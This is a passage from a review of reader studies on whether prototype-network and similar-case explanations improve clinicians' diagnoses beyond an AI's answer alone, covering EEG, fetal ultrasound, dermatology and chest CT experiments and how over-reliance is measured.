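In the traditional column, a sequence is "appropriate" if and only if it ends in a right decision, so appropriate reliance in that sense is just accuracy. Two papers could also report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour. Among the 20 AI errors in the invented experiment, the traditional view finds over-reliance in 16 with the answer alone and 18 with similar cases, a rise from 80% to 90%. Schemmer and colleagues would leave out the ten cases the clinician had wrong from the start and report a rise from 60% to 80%. The dominance view uses "beneficial over-reliance" for a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, which almost everyone else would call a success.

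Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 studies they surveyed reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Ten used the ratio for switching and nine used the ratio for holding firm. They want the field to settle on common measures, and these differences are a fair reason to do so. Their survey is less useful as a guide to clinicians, because the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI.

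In 20 of the 22, people also had to decide once before seeing the advice. The ratios can't be calculated without this first decision, because they depend on who was right at the start. But deciding first may change the result, since a clinician who has committed to an answer has had to think about the case and may defend that answer afterwards. Many clinical systems show the AI's output as soon as the image opens, so these experiments could underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use. One remedy is to show some clinicians the AI's answer immediately and compare their accuracy with that of an unaided group, separately for the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong.

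### Which measures to report together

Strong and colleagues recommend combining trust ratings, observed behaviour such as taking or overriding advice, and calibration measures that link reliance to correctness, under different error rates and time pressures. For case-based explanations, a short record of each case can supply most of this. It would include the clinician's first decision, the AI's answer, and the clinician's final decision, confidence and time taken, both when the AI gives only its answer and when it also shows similar cases.

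The most important result from that record is clinicians' accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong, reported separately for the two conditions. Readers can use these figures to calculate $G$, $L$ and the break-even accuracy, and can apply them to an AI that errs more or less often than the one tested. Researchers should also report the two ratios, which show whether a change came from accepting good advice or from giving up good judgements. For numerical estimates, they can use the mean error and the weight of advice instead, if they split both by whether the AI was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate.

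Researchers should report the counts along with the ratios. In the invented experiment, the fall from 0.40 to 0.20 is a difference of only two decisions, which nobody could distinguish from chance in real data. Small counts are hard to avoid because a good AI makes few errors, and clinicians will have had the right answer in only some of those cases. Experimenters can deliberately include extra AI errors, but the study's overall accuracy then doesn't describe any real clinic. This is another reason to report the results for right and wrong advice separately and use the break-even formula to translate them to real clinics.

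Trust ratings are still worth collecting because they may reveal that clinicians would refuse to use a display that helps them, or would welcome one that doesn't. Measuring confidence shows whether a clinician who accepts a wrong answer has doubts and might order another test. Recording time shows how much time the extra pictures add to a working day, and whether clinicians looked at them long enough to have compared them with the patient's.

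## Do explanations from prototype networks improve diagnosis beyond the AI's answer alone?

Only two reader studies seem to have measured how a prototype network changes clinicians' decisions. Barnett and colleagues tested one on brain-wave recordings, and Nicolson and colleagues tested another on fetal ultrasound images. In both, clinicians did much better with the system than without it. Only the ultrasound study also tested clinicians with the AI's answer alone, and the further improvement from adding explanations was too small to distinguish from chance.

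### The EEG study

The eight people who completed the EEG study included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors with training in neurology, stroke, dermatology or neurophysiology. Barnett and colleagues deliberately chose people who were not EEG experts, because they want the system to help intensive-care staff when no neurologist is available. The participants received basic training materials and then classified the same 100 recordings in both rounds, choosing one of the six classes or "no idea". The recordings came in a different order each time, and nobody received feedback.

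In the assisted round, a caption named the class of the displayed prototype, for example "GRDA" (generalized rhythmic delta activity, slow rhythmic waves on both sides of the brain). Participants could therefore usually read the network's answer from the caption as well as from the bar chart of class probabilities, so hiding the chart would not have hidden the answer.

In their preprint, Barnett and colleagues list the individual results behind the average rise from 47% to 71%:

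| Participant | Round completed first | Unaided | Assisted | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unaided | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| 2 | Unaided | 40% | 64% | 24 |
| 3 | Unaided | 47% | 65% | 18 |
| 5 | Unaided | 48% | 75% | 27 |
| 8 | Unaided | 52% | 79% | 27 |
| 4 | Assisted | 48% | 82% | 34 |
| 6 | Assisted | 44% | 59% | 15 |
| 7 | Assisted | 56% | 67% | 11 |

All eight participants improved with the assistance. If it made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all eight rising would be 1 in 256. The paper's stronger claim, that every participant improved significantly, depends on a one-sided test. For participant 7, that test gives a p-value of 0.043, which would be about 0.086 in the more usual two-sided test. This hardly affects the result for the group as a whole.

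Practice doesn't explain the gain either. Participants who started unaided scored 27 points higher on average with assistance, and those who started with assistance scored 20 points higher with it. The difference between the groups is roughly what one would expect if people do a few points better in their second round. Averaging the two groups cancels out this practice effect and leaves a gain of 23.5 points.

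Dropout is a more serious worry, since only eight of the 13 people invited finished. Two of the other five stopped after their first round. But even if all five had finished and gained nothing, the average gain would still have been 15 points.

Participants also improved on seizures, the most urgent class, recognising 45% of them unaided and 65% with assistance. The share of seizures they classed as "other" fell from 25% to 13%.

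The AI assistance as a whole clearly helped on these recordings, but how much it would help on a ward is less certain. Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which the expert annotators largely agreed, with equal numbers from each of the six classes, so about a sixth were seizures. The 100 recordings came from a much larger test set. *Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reports 549 seizures among the 35,740 segments in that set, or 1.5%.

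Recordings that experts agree on are probably easier for the network too, because it was trained on the experts' votes. If so, its advice was more accurate than on an ordinary sample, and copying it helped participants more. Neither the article nor the preprint gives the network's accuracy on the 100 recordings. If it got 85 right, the participants would have done better by accepting every answer. Without the network's accuracy and a breakdown of participants' results by whether the network was right, readers can't calculate over-reliance or the break-even accuracy.

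The selection also left out many of the recordings on which prototypes might be most informative. The network's 15 two-class prototypes are meant for in-between recordings, on which experts tend to disagree. For example, lateralized periodic discharges that match a prototype halfway between their own class and "seizure" tend to be faster than others or to resemble seizures in some other way. Barnett and colleagues argue that knowing this could help a doctor choose between mild and aggressive treatment. This is plausible, although two tall bars in the chart would convey some of the same information. The study could not have detected this benefit because it counted only whether participants picked the one correct class.

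### Which part of the screen helped?

The only evidence on this is a few anonymous comments from participants. Barnett and colleagues quote one comment that it was "useful to have the probabilities" and another that the AI was worst at finding a comparable EEG. A participant also asked for a more diverse set of prototypes. These remarks suggest that the bar chart helped more than the prototype, but they can't replace an answer-only condition.

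The prototypes may have worked as an atlas. All seven people who completed the final survey felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after the assisted round, while only three felt this after the unaided round. All seven would also recommend the system to people learning to read EEGs.

The three participants who began with the assisted round averaged 49% when they later worked alone, compared with 46% for the five who had not yet seen the AI. A higher score would be expected if the assisted round had taught them much, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance or ordinary practice. People often feel that they have learned something from an example but cannot apply it two weeks later.

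Two other results are just as ambiguous. Participants took about 32 seconds per recording with assistance and 25 without it. They may have spent the extra time comparing the prototype with the patient's recording, or reading the chart. Two participants chose the same class 62% of the time with assistance, up from 47% without it. More consistent readings are welcome in a field where experts often disagree, but participants would also agree more often if they copied the AI's answer.

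### The claim about an earlier study

Two news articles report the missing comparison, but neither names the earlier study it relies on. Kingery (2024), in the Duke University press release *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives*, wrote that the participants had also done better than people using a similar "black box" algorithm in a previous study. TechTarget's *Interpretable machine learning helps clinicians classify EEG anomalies* repeated the claim and wrongly called the eight participants experts.

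The most likely source of evidence on the effect of the AI's answer alone is the work of Jing and colleagues, who built a black-box network called SPaRCNet from the same collection of recordings. Barnett and colleagues used SPaRCNet both as the starting point for their own network and as the benchmark for it. Jing and colleagues compared SPaRCNet with 20 experts, and on one standard measure it outperformed between 20% and 75% of them, depending on the class. However, they did not test whether clinicians classified recordings more accurately with its help.

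*Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* (2023) did not test this directly; the closest it came was a small trial in its supplement. One expert reviewed SPaRCNet's labels for 15 long recordings, accepting or replacing each one, which took about two minutes for a 12-hour recording. The researchers measured the expert's speed but not accuracy.

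The press claim probably comes from a comparison between the two networks. Barnett and colleagues report an average area under the curve of 0.91 for the prototype network and 0.89 for SPaRCNet. The area under the curve is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen recording from a given class than to a randomly chosen one from outside it. Kingery quotes Cynthia Rudin, one of the study's senior authors, making the same point about the networks' accuracy.

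Even that advantage may not come from the prototypes, because the new network analyses 50 seconds of EEG and SPaRCNet analyses ten. It does suggest that a hospital wouldn't have to give up accuracy to get a network with prototypes, but it doesn't show whether clinicians decide better when they see the prototypes. Kingery may have had another study in mind, though a comparison between different people reading different recordings wouldn't show that either. The press release is also wrong that the model "almost doubles" accuracy, since a rise from 47% to 71% is an increase of about half.

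### The gestational-age study

Nicolson and colleagues recruited nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics. Seven of the ten perform obstetric scans every day. The researchers adapted ProtoPNet, the bird-classifying network, to estimate gestational age. Because ProtoPNet outputs classes rather than numbers, they divided weeks 13 to 42 of pregnancy into 13 ranges, most about two weeks long. The model outputs one of these ranges, such as 18 to 20 weeks.

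The model has 65 prototypes, too many to show with every image, so the researchers removed the weaker connections between prototypes and ages and retrained it. The four prototypes shown then accounted for an average of 80% of the model's reasoning, up from 42%.

The clinicians estimated each fetus's age from an image of its head three times, at least a day apart. They worked first unaided, then with the model's range, and finally with both the range and an explanation. The explanation consisted of prototypes and heat maps, with the instruction that the highlighted regions of the old images look like regions of the new one. Because the clinicians received the prototypes and heat maps together, the study can't show how the prototypes alone would have affected their estimates.

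| Measure | Unaided | Answer only | Answer with explanation | p-value for adding the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 0.6 |
| Estimates inside the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.084 |
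| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 | 0.014 |
| Time per image | – | 17.2 s | 19.6 s | 0.66 |

(A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.)

The AI's answer alone reduced the clinicians' mean error by 7.8 days, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Adding the explanation reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which could easily be due to chance. Every measure of reliance rose slightly, while reported trust either fell or stayed the same.

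The model alone had a mean error of 9.4 days, so these clinicians would have done better, on average, by copying its estimates. Seeing the model's answer closed a little over half of the gap between their unaided error and the model's, and adding the explanation closed another tenth. With the explanation shown, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. Following the model more often would probably have improved the clinicians' estimates, but the explanations did not clearly lead them to do so.

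Confidence is the only measure in the table that changed significantly when the explanations appeared, and it changed by just 0.06 of a point on a five-point scale. Ten people are too few to produce the very small p-value that the researchers report for the earlier rise, so the test seems to have treated every estimate as independent. Estimates from the same person aren't independent, so the result is less certain than the test implies.

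Clinicians who found the explanations helpful gave fewer middling confidence ratings when they had explanations, and more ratings of 2 and 4. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that these clinicians were using the explanations to calibrate their confidence. To confirm this, a study would have to show that the estimates they rated 4 were more accurate than those they rated 2.

Taking part also seems to have made some clinicians less enthusiastic about the technology. The clinicians' average agreement that they would be comfortable using such algorithms for this task in their own practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 afterwards (p = 0.046). The second questionnaire came after all three stages, so the drop might reflect the model's answers, its explanations or the tedium of judging 195 images.

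### Differences between clinicians

Adding the explanations to the AI's answer reduced error by 1.4 days on average, but the effect varied by clinician. Error fell for six clinicians, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. Nicolson and colleagues present this variation as their main finding and publish each clinician's change next to a comment on how the explanations influenced them.

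Some of these pairs fit the idea that explanations build trust and trust improves performance. One clinician wrote that seeing which area the model was looking at had increased their trust and understanding. Their share of estimates inside the model's range rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. The explanations made another clinician lose interest in the algorithm's predictions, to the point of not revealing them. This clinician's agreement with the model dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. Their last stage was partly a return to unaided work, so the increase in error may mostly come from ignoring an accurate model.

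Other pairs don't fit. A clinician whose agreement with the model stayed low, at 29% and then 37%, also improved by 7.1 days. This clinician said the algorithm had shown where to look, although it was sometimes "completely off". The examples may have improved the clinician's own judgement without leading to deference, the benefit described earlier, or the improvement could have come from practice. Another clinician improved by 2.8 days but said the explanations had not really had an influence. The clinician whose performance worsened most, by 4.6 days, criticised nothing about the explanations and found it interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion.

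Nicolson and colleagues take the correlation of −0.74 between rated helpfulness and change in error to mean that clinicians could tell when explanations were helping them. A simpler possibility is that some clinicians took the explanations as a reason to follow the model. They would have improved, since the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, and they would probably have called the explanations helpful. With a less accurate model, the same people might have rated the explanations just as highly and done worse.

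The researchers also tested whether characteristics such as age, clinical experience and prior opinions of AI predicted who would benefit, but none did. The only significant predictors were the clinicians' opinions of the explanations, which they gave after finishing. If this holds more generally, a hospital would have to let clinicians try prototypes and check their results before deciding who should see them. But ten people are too few to rule out useful predictors. With a group that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, and few personal characteristics predict anything in medicine that well.

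It's also unclear how much of the variation the explanations caused. People's estimates vary from day to day even when they see the same information. Two clinicians gave estimates within the model's range for every image in both stages, yet their results still changed by 1.1 and 0.4 days. Clinicians whose estimates fell outside the range could vary more. A control group that judged the images twice with only the model's answer would have shown how large these changes are without explanations. Day-to-day variation probably doesn't account for a change of seven days, but it could account for several of the smaller changes.

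### How much can ten clinicians show?

A non-significant result from ten people is weak evidence that explanations do nothing. Nicolson and colleagues obtained their p-value of 0.6 from a test meant for two separate groups, although the same ten people took part in both stages. A more suitable test, which uses the published individual changes to compare each clinician with herself, gives a p-value of about 0.35 and a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. So the explanations might have reduced the error by more than half as much as the AI's answer did, or increased it slightly.

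*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested another kind of explanation with a larger sample. In the study, 76 dermatologists judged skin lesions with an AI's answer alone and then with explanations as well. The explanations raised their average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Relative to the spread between participants, this gain is almost exactly as large as the one in the gestational-age study, at about 0.3 standard deviations. The gestational-age study had little chance of finding a significant effect of this size because it had only ten participants. A study would need about 90 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

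With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. The mix of gains and losses among the ten clinicians is therefore not unusual, and it doesn't by itself show that prototypes suit some people and confuse others.

Because the order of the stages was fixed, practice could have produced the whole 1.4-day improvement, or fatigue could have hidden a larger one. Adding participants would not have solved this. The researchers could have shown half of the clinicians the explanations before the answer-only stage, though those clinicians might have remembered some of what they had seen.

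Judging a fetus's age by eye was also an unfamiliar task. Sonographers normally measure structures, such as the circumference of the head, and compare the measurements with a growth chart. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that there are no experts in judging age by eye. This left a lot of room for the model's answer to help, so the 7.8-day improvement probably overstates what the same answer would add to an ordinary scan with measurements.

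The unfamiliar task probably put the prototypes at a disadvantage. An explanation of the form "this looks like that" helps only someone who can judge the resemblance. A clinician who has never learned how a fetus's skull differs between 28 and 32 weeks can't easily tell a good match from a poor one. One clinician complained that the boxes and heat maps often "bore no relationship to the test image", and that the model sometimes picked out the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead. None of the ten clinicians had used heat maps to analyse images before. Radiologists looking for a familiar type of tumour, or clinicians with months of practice with the display, might benefit more from the explanations.

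### Later work on prototype networks

Since then, researchers have mostly continued to ask people whether the prototypes look right. A recent example is *ProtoSSL* (2026), a system that learns prototypes for electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In its user study, seven final-year medical students judged prototypes from two models without knowing which model was which. They assessed whether each prototype was a good example of the predicted diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the patient's ECG. The researchers conclude that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have the prototypes that people prefer.

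That is a useful warning for developers who choose between networks by accuracy alone. But the students made no diagnoses, and the researchers included only cases that both models had classified correctly, to keep the quality of the explanations separate from the accuracy of the answers. That is reasonable for comparing two sets of prototypes. But a clinician could use a prototype to catch an error only if the match looked less convincing when the answer was wrong, and the study couldn't test this without wrong answers.

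The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports a clinical assessment of ProtoPNet on breast masses in mammograms. A radiologist found the explanations highly plausible and intuitive for malignant masses, but not for benign ones. The thesis concludes that this currently rules out using the network in clinics, while noting that radiologists themselves find malignant masses easier to recognise. If the examples supporting cancer are better than those against it, a radiologist may lean towards cancer even when the network's malignant and benign answers are equally reliable. Nobody seems to have tested this with a prototype network.

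Neither project compared diagnosis with and without the prototypes, and as of late 2026 no reader study since the gestational-age study appears to have done so. Such a study may exist in a particular specialty's literature, but for now the evidence on clinicians' decisions comes from 18 people.

### What the answer and the prototypes each contribute

In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians' error fell from 23.5 days to 14.3 with the explainable AI, but 85% of that improvement came from seeing the AI's answer, before any clinician saw a prototype. If the researchers had left out the answer-only stage, as in the EEG study, they would have reported only the full reduction, which was large and statistically convincing, and many readers would have credited the explanations.

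The same percentage may not apply to the EEG study, where the prototypes may well have contributed more. They were whole recordings of named patterns with visible features, and a nurse who has just read a short guide to those patterns can probably compare two recordings more easily than a sonographer can compare two patches of skull. But the bar chart gave non-experts an answer to a question they got wrong more than half the time, and they could follow it without comparing anything. A third round with the prototype panel hidden would have separated the effect of the prototypes from that of the bar chart.

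The evidence is therefore reasonably good that the AI's answer improves diagnosis, at least where the network is more accurate than the clinicians and they have no expert to ask. The best estimate for adding prototypes is a small improvement with a wide margin of error on both sides, and it comes from a single study that showed them together with heat maps. Hospitals have no good reason yet to accept a less accurate network because it comes with prototypes. If two networks are equally accurate, prototypes add at most a few seconds per case, based on the gestational-age study, and some clinicians like them.

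The explanations could still be useful if they helped clinicians notice when the network was wrong, even if they had little effect on average accuracy. Neither paper reports clinicians' accuracy separately for the network's good and bad answers. The closest measure is appropriate reliance, which rose from 65.8% to 69.2%. Over 65 images, that is about two more appropriate decisions per clinician. Because the model's answers were usually better than the clinicians' own, they could have made those two decisions just by following the model a little more often.

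## Do retrieved similar cases improve diagnosis?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested similar images retrieved from an archive as explanations for AI advice on skin disease. Its participants were 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students, which probably makes it the largest experiment on case-based explanations in medicine. It included an answer-only condition and, unlike the two prototype studies, reported results separately for right and wrong advice. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) quotes figures from the journal version that match those in the preprint.

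Similar images made little measurable difference in this experiment once people had the AI's answer. In two earlier studies, radiologists who saw retrieved scans without a separate AI diagnosis did better than radiologists working unaided, although in one the improvement could have been due to chance.

### How the skin-disease experiments worked

Each participant diagnosed 12 photographs with one of four randomly assigned kinds of assistance. The answer-only group saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The other groups saw the diagnosis with a heat map, with three similar images, or with a short written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can also analyse images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the AI's diagnosis and asked it to explain the reasons for it.

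A program found the similar images by comparing the AI's internal description of the photograph with its descriptions of the training images. Each description is a list of numbers, and the program measured the angle between the lists, as the EEG network does. It chose two images with the same skin tone as the patient's and one with the opposite tone. All three showed the condition that the AI had diagnosed. If the AI called a harmless mole a melanoma, the participant saw three melanomas and no harmless moles, even ones that looked just like the patient's.

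Xu and colleagues mention a confidence figure only when they describe the answer-only condition. If the other screens left out that figure, the comparison measures the combined effect of adding the images and removing the confidence figure.

About half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the rest saw the AI's diagnosis immediately. The change in a person's accuracy with assistance could be measured only in the first group, which had roughly 78 lay people and 19 physicians for each kind of assistance.

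### Lay people

The lay participants read a short guide to melanoma and then decided whether each of the 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on ten of them, which is close to the network's real accuracy. Participants got 69.7% right unaided and 75.8% with assistance. They would have scored 83.3% by copying every answer the AI gave.

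| Assistance | Change in accuracy (points) | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Answer with heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Answer with similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Answer with written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, adding similar images raised accuracy by 2.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.4 points when the AI was wrong. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, lower accuracy when the AI was wrong means more agreement with it, so the images increased agreement by almost the same amount in both cases. This would be expected if the images made the AI's answer more convincing without helping anyone judge whether it was correct.

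The break-even accuracy is 2.4/(2.3 + 2.4), or about 51%. The AI in the experiment was far more accurate than this, so the images gave an overall gain of 1.5 points. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, the same figures would give a gain of only 0.4 points.

Each participant received wrong advice only twice, so the group shown similar images made about 156 decisions on wrong advice, and 2.4 percentage points is about four of them. The 95% confidence interval for the images' overall effect runs from 1.9 points worse than the answer alone to 5.0 points better. Only the written explanations differed significantly from the answer alone. They widened the gap between participants' results on right and wrong advice.

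Another reason to doubt the 1.5-point advantage is that the group with similar images started 1.5 points below the answer-only group, according to the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for age, gender and other characteristics. It then gained 1.5 points more, so the two groups finished level. A group that starts low by chance tends to improve more, whatever it sees, so comparing gains may exaggerate the benefit here, although it is usually a sensible way to handle the normal chance differences between randomly assigned groups.

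Poor sets of similar images don't seem to have made people less likely to follow the AI. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for how accurate it was and how much it could support a diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by an estimated seven points more with poorly rated image sets than with well-rated ones. That difference could easily be chance, but people using the images to check the AI should have been more suspicious of the poor sets. Poorly rated written explanations were even more persuasive. When the AI was right, they improved accuracy by about nine points more than poorly rated image sets did.

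The improvement was also less useful than the totals suggest. Across all four kinds of assistance, recognition of ordinary moles rose by 11.1 points, so people raised fewer false alarms, but recognition of melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The similar images made no visible difference to confidence, which rose by 1.3 points with them and 1.9 with the answer alone. Xu and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the AI and considered it reliable, but they used the scores to adjust their statistics and did not compare them between kinds of assistance, so the experiment does not show whether similar images raise reported trust. Lay people with higher scores were more likely to be what the researchers call "deferential", meaning that they got at least some images right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. Among physicians, the scores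 had no clear connection with deference.

### Physicians

The physicians had a much harder task because they had only a photograph, with no medical history, and had to type up to three diagnoses. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a common eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer that appears in the skin). The rest showed one of 30 other conditions. Unaided, the physicians named the right condition first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their diagnoses in 16.1%.

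| Assistance | Gain, first diagnosis (points) | Gain, any of three diagnoses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Answer with heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Answer with similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Answer with written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The AI's answer helped enormously, but nothing in the table suggests that adding similar images helped further. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, makes the stronger claim that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The answer-only group did gain the most on the first diagnosis, but the heat-map group gained the most when any of the three diagnoses counts. On either measure, the difference between similar images and the answer alone could easily be chance. For the first diagnosis, the confidence interval runs from 18.2 points worse with the images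 to 8.4 points better.

The starting levels also matter here. In the statistical model, the physicians who would later see similar images began about seven points above the answer-only group. They gained less but still finished two or three points ahead. The answer alone therefore looks better when judged by gains and the images slightly better when judged by final accuracy, but with about 19 physicians in each group, the evidence for either conclusion is weak.

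The AI was also more accurate in the experiment than on Xu and colleagues' full test set. They chose the photographs so that it would be right about 79% of the time, but its average accuracy across the four main conditions was 48% on the full set. If wrong AI answers did not lower physicians' accuracy, as the researchers report, the gain of about 21 points in first diagnoses would shrink to about 13 at 48% accuracy. The value of the similar images could also change, but these data don't show in which direction.

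### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any kind of assistance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise, and they contrast this resilience with the lay people's deference. If that were right, it would be reassuring about the use of similar images, because doctors could see three convincing pictures of the wrong disease without being misled.

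However, the physicians rarely had a correct diagnosis that a wrong answer from the AI could make them abandon. About 77 of them gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and each saw two or three wrong answers from the AI, which makes roughly 190 decisions. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, they would have started with the right diagnosis in about 22 of these, or five or six for each kind of assistance. That is too few for the experiment to show much resistance to the AI's wrong answers, or much harm from them.

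Accuracy also misses most of the ways in which a physician could follow wrong advice on this task. Suppose a physician first writes "psoriasis" for a rash caused by Lyme disease, then changes it to "pityriasis rosea" because of the AI's advice. She has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy hasn't changed because both answers are wrong. This couldn't happen with the lay people, who had only two options, so anyone who switched to a wrong answer must have been right before. To measure whether physicians resisted wrong advice, the researchers would need to count how often their final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. The typed answers should make this possible, but the published analysis uses accuracy.

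The label "deferential" has the same weakness. A physician who was right 11.5% of the time and ignored the AI completely would still have about a three-in-four chance of misdiagnosing every case the AI got wrong. She would then count as deferential as long as she got something right elsewhere. A lay person with 70% accuracy would have only a 9% chance of missing both images the AI got wrong if working unaided.

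This makes the comparison with medical students hard to interpret. The comparison was useful because the students did the same task as the physicians, whereas Xu and colleagues say the lay and physician experiments aren't directly comparable. Students were more often deferential than physicians, by 6.7 percentage points after adjustment, and participants who knew less about skin disease were more often deferential than those who knew more. But people who know less will also be wrong more often without any influence from the AI. The same objection applies to the finding that deferential participants had lower unaided accuracy, although the overlap is smaller for lay people.

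Another possible explanation is that the physicians were reluctant to follow the AI even when it was right. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but the physicians finished with the right condition in first place only about 33% of the time, and among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time. So they often ranked the AI's correct answer second or third, or left it out, which is under-reliance on a large scale. A doctor who is reluctant to follow an AI will avoid some of its mistakes without needing to recognise them.

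Clinicians' own initial diagnoses of these photographs were wrong almost nine times out of ten. Xuhai Xu told MIT News that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, but that may well describe work with familiar diseases better than it describes this task.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

In most experiments, participants make an unaided decision before they see the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues tested both this order and the reverse. Participants who saw the AI's output first diagnosed each image with its help, then reconsidered their diagnosis with the output hidden, so everyone made two decisions per image.

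Average accuracy was about the same in both orders. In the final round, the two orders differed by 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for physicians, and both differences could easily be due to chance. When each group had the AI's output on the screen, estimated accuracy differed by less than one point between the orders. Requiring a first decision therefore doesn't seem to have changed how much people gained overall, which is somewhat reassuring about the experiments that require one.

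The researchers nevertheless conclude that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. They base this on the share of deferential participants, which among lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first. Among physicians with written explanations, it was 19 points higher, or 12 after adjustment. With similar images, the adjusted difference was about 10 points for lay people and 9 for physicians. Most estimates agree in direction, but none of the adjusted differences is statistically significant, and the physician results rely on the doubtful measure described above.

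*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the effect more confidently and quotes him as saying that it was visible even among physicians. Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first may still be sensible, since it takes little effort and gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, but this experiment doesn't show that it prevents errors.

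### Similar images in place of the AI's answer

Philipp Tschandl, one of Xu's co-authors, had already led a large test of similar images. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 people with varying clinical experience to diagnose magnified images of skin lesions, first unaided and then with one of several kinds of support. One kind was a list of the AI's probabilities for each possible diagnosis. Another was a set of similar images with known diagnoses, shown without the probabilities.

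The AI's probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but the similar images it provided brought no comparable improvement. Because both came from an AI, the difference probably lies in what people could do with them. A probability such as "melanoma, 80%" gives people an answer, while a page of labelled lesions leaves them to decide which ones resemble the patient's and how much each should count. Participants had to do this on a website also designed for phones, so radiologists at a workstation might get more out of the same images.

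Xu and colleagues cite the study by Tschandl and colleagues to support their view that experts use AI better than non-experts do. But Tschandl and colleagues also found that faulty AI support could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts. They tested wrong probabilities, not wrong similar images, so their result doesn't show whether images would have been more or less harmful. It is still a reason not to rely on expertise to protect against faulty AI.

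### Retrieved chest scans

The best results for retrieved cases come from radiology, in diagnosing interstitial lung diseases, which inflame or scar the tissue around the lungs' air sacs. These diseases have different causes and treatments, but radiologists find them hard to tell apart because many look alike on a computed tomography (CT) scan.

In *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis with Chest CT* (2022), Choe, Hwang and colleagues gave eight readers the scans of 80 patients, each with one of four interstitial lung diseases. The readers diagnosed the scans unaided, then again two weeks later with the three most similar scans from an archive and their confirmed diagnoses. The retrieval program measured similarity by how much of the lung each type of abnormality covered and where it was, and did not give a diagnosis itself.

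Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Agreement among the readers also rose, from 0.32 to 0.47 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

This gain is larger than the one similar images produced in either skin study, but it was measured against unaided reading. The three retrieved scans came with labels, and there were only four possible diseases. If two or three labels agreed, the reader in effect had a prediction, and she could have improved by copying it without looking at the scans. A condition that showed only the three labels would have revealed how much the scans contributed. Some of the gain may also come from practice because the assisted session came second, although two weeks between sessions is a reasonable gap.

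Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022) tested a retrieval system under conditions closer to ordinary work in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation of chest CTs of patients with diffuse parenchymal lung disease*. Eight radiologists, four of them still in training, read 108 scans at a normal workstation, half with the system and half without. The patients had 22 diagnoses among them. The system searched 6,542 scans for similar patterns of abnormality and provided background information, including a list of diseases that could cause the pattern.

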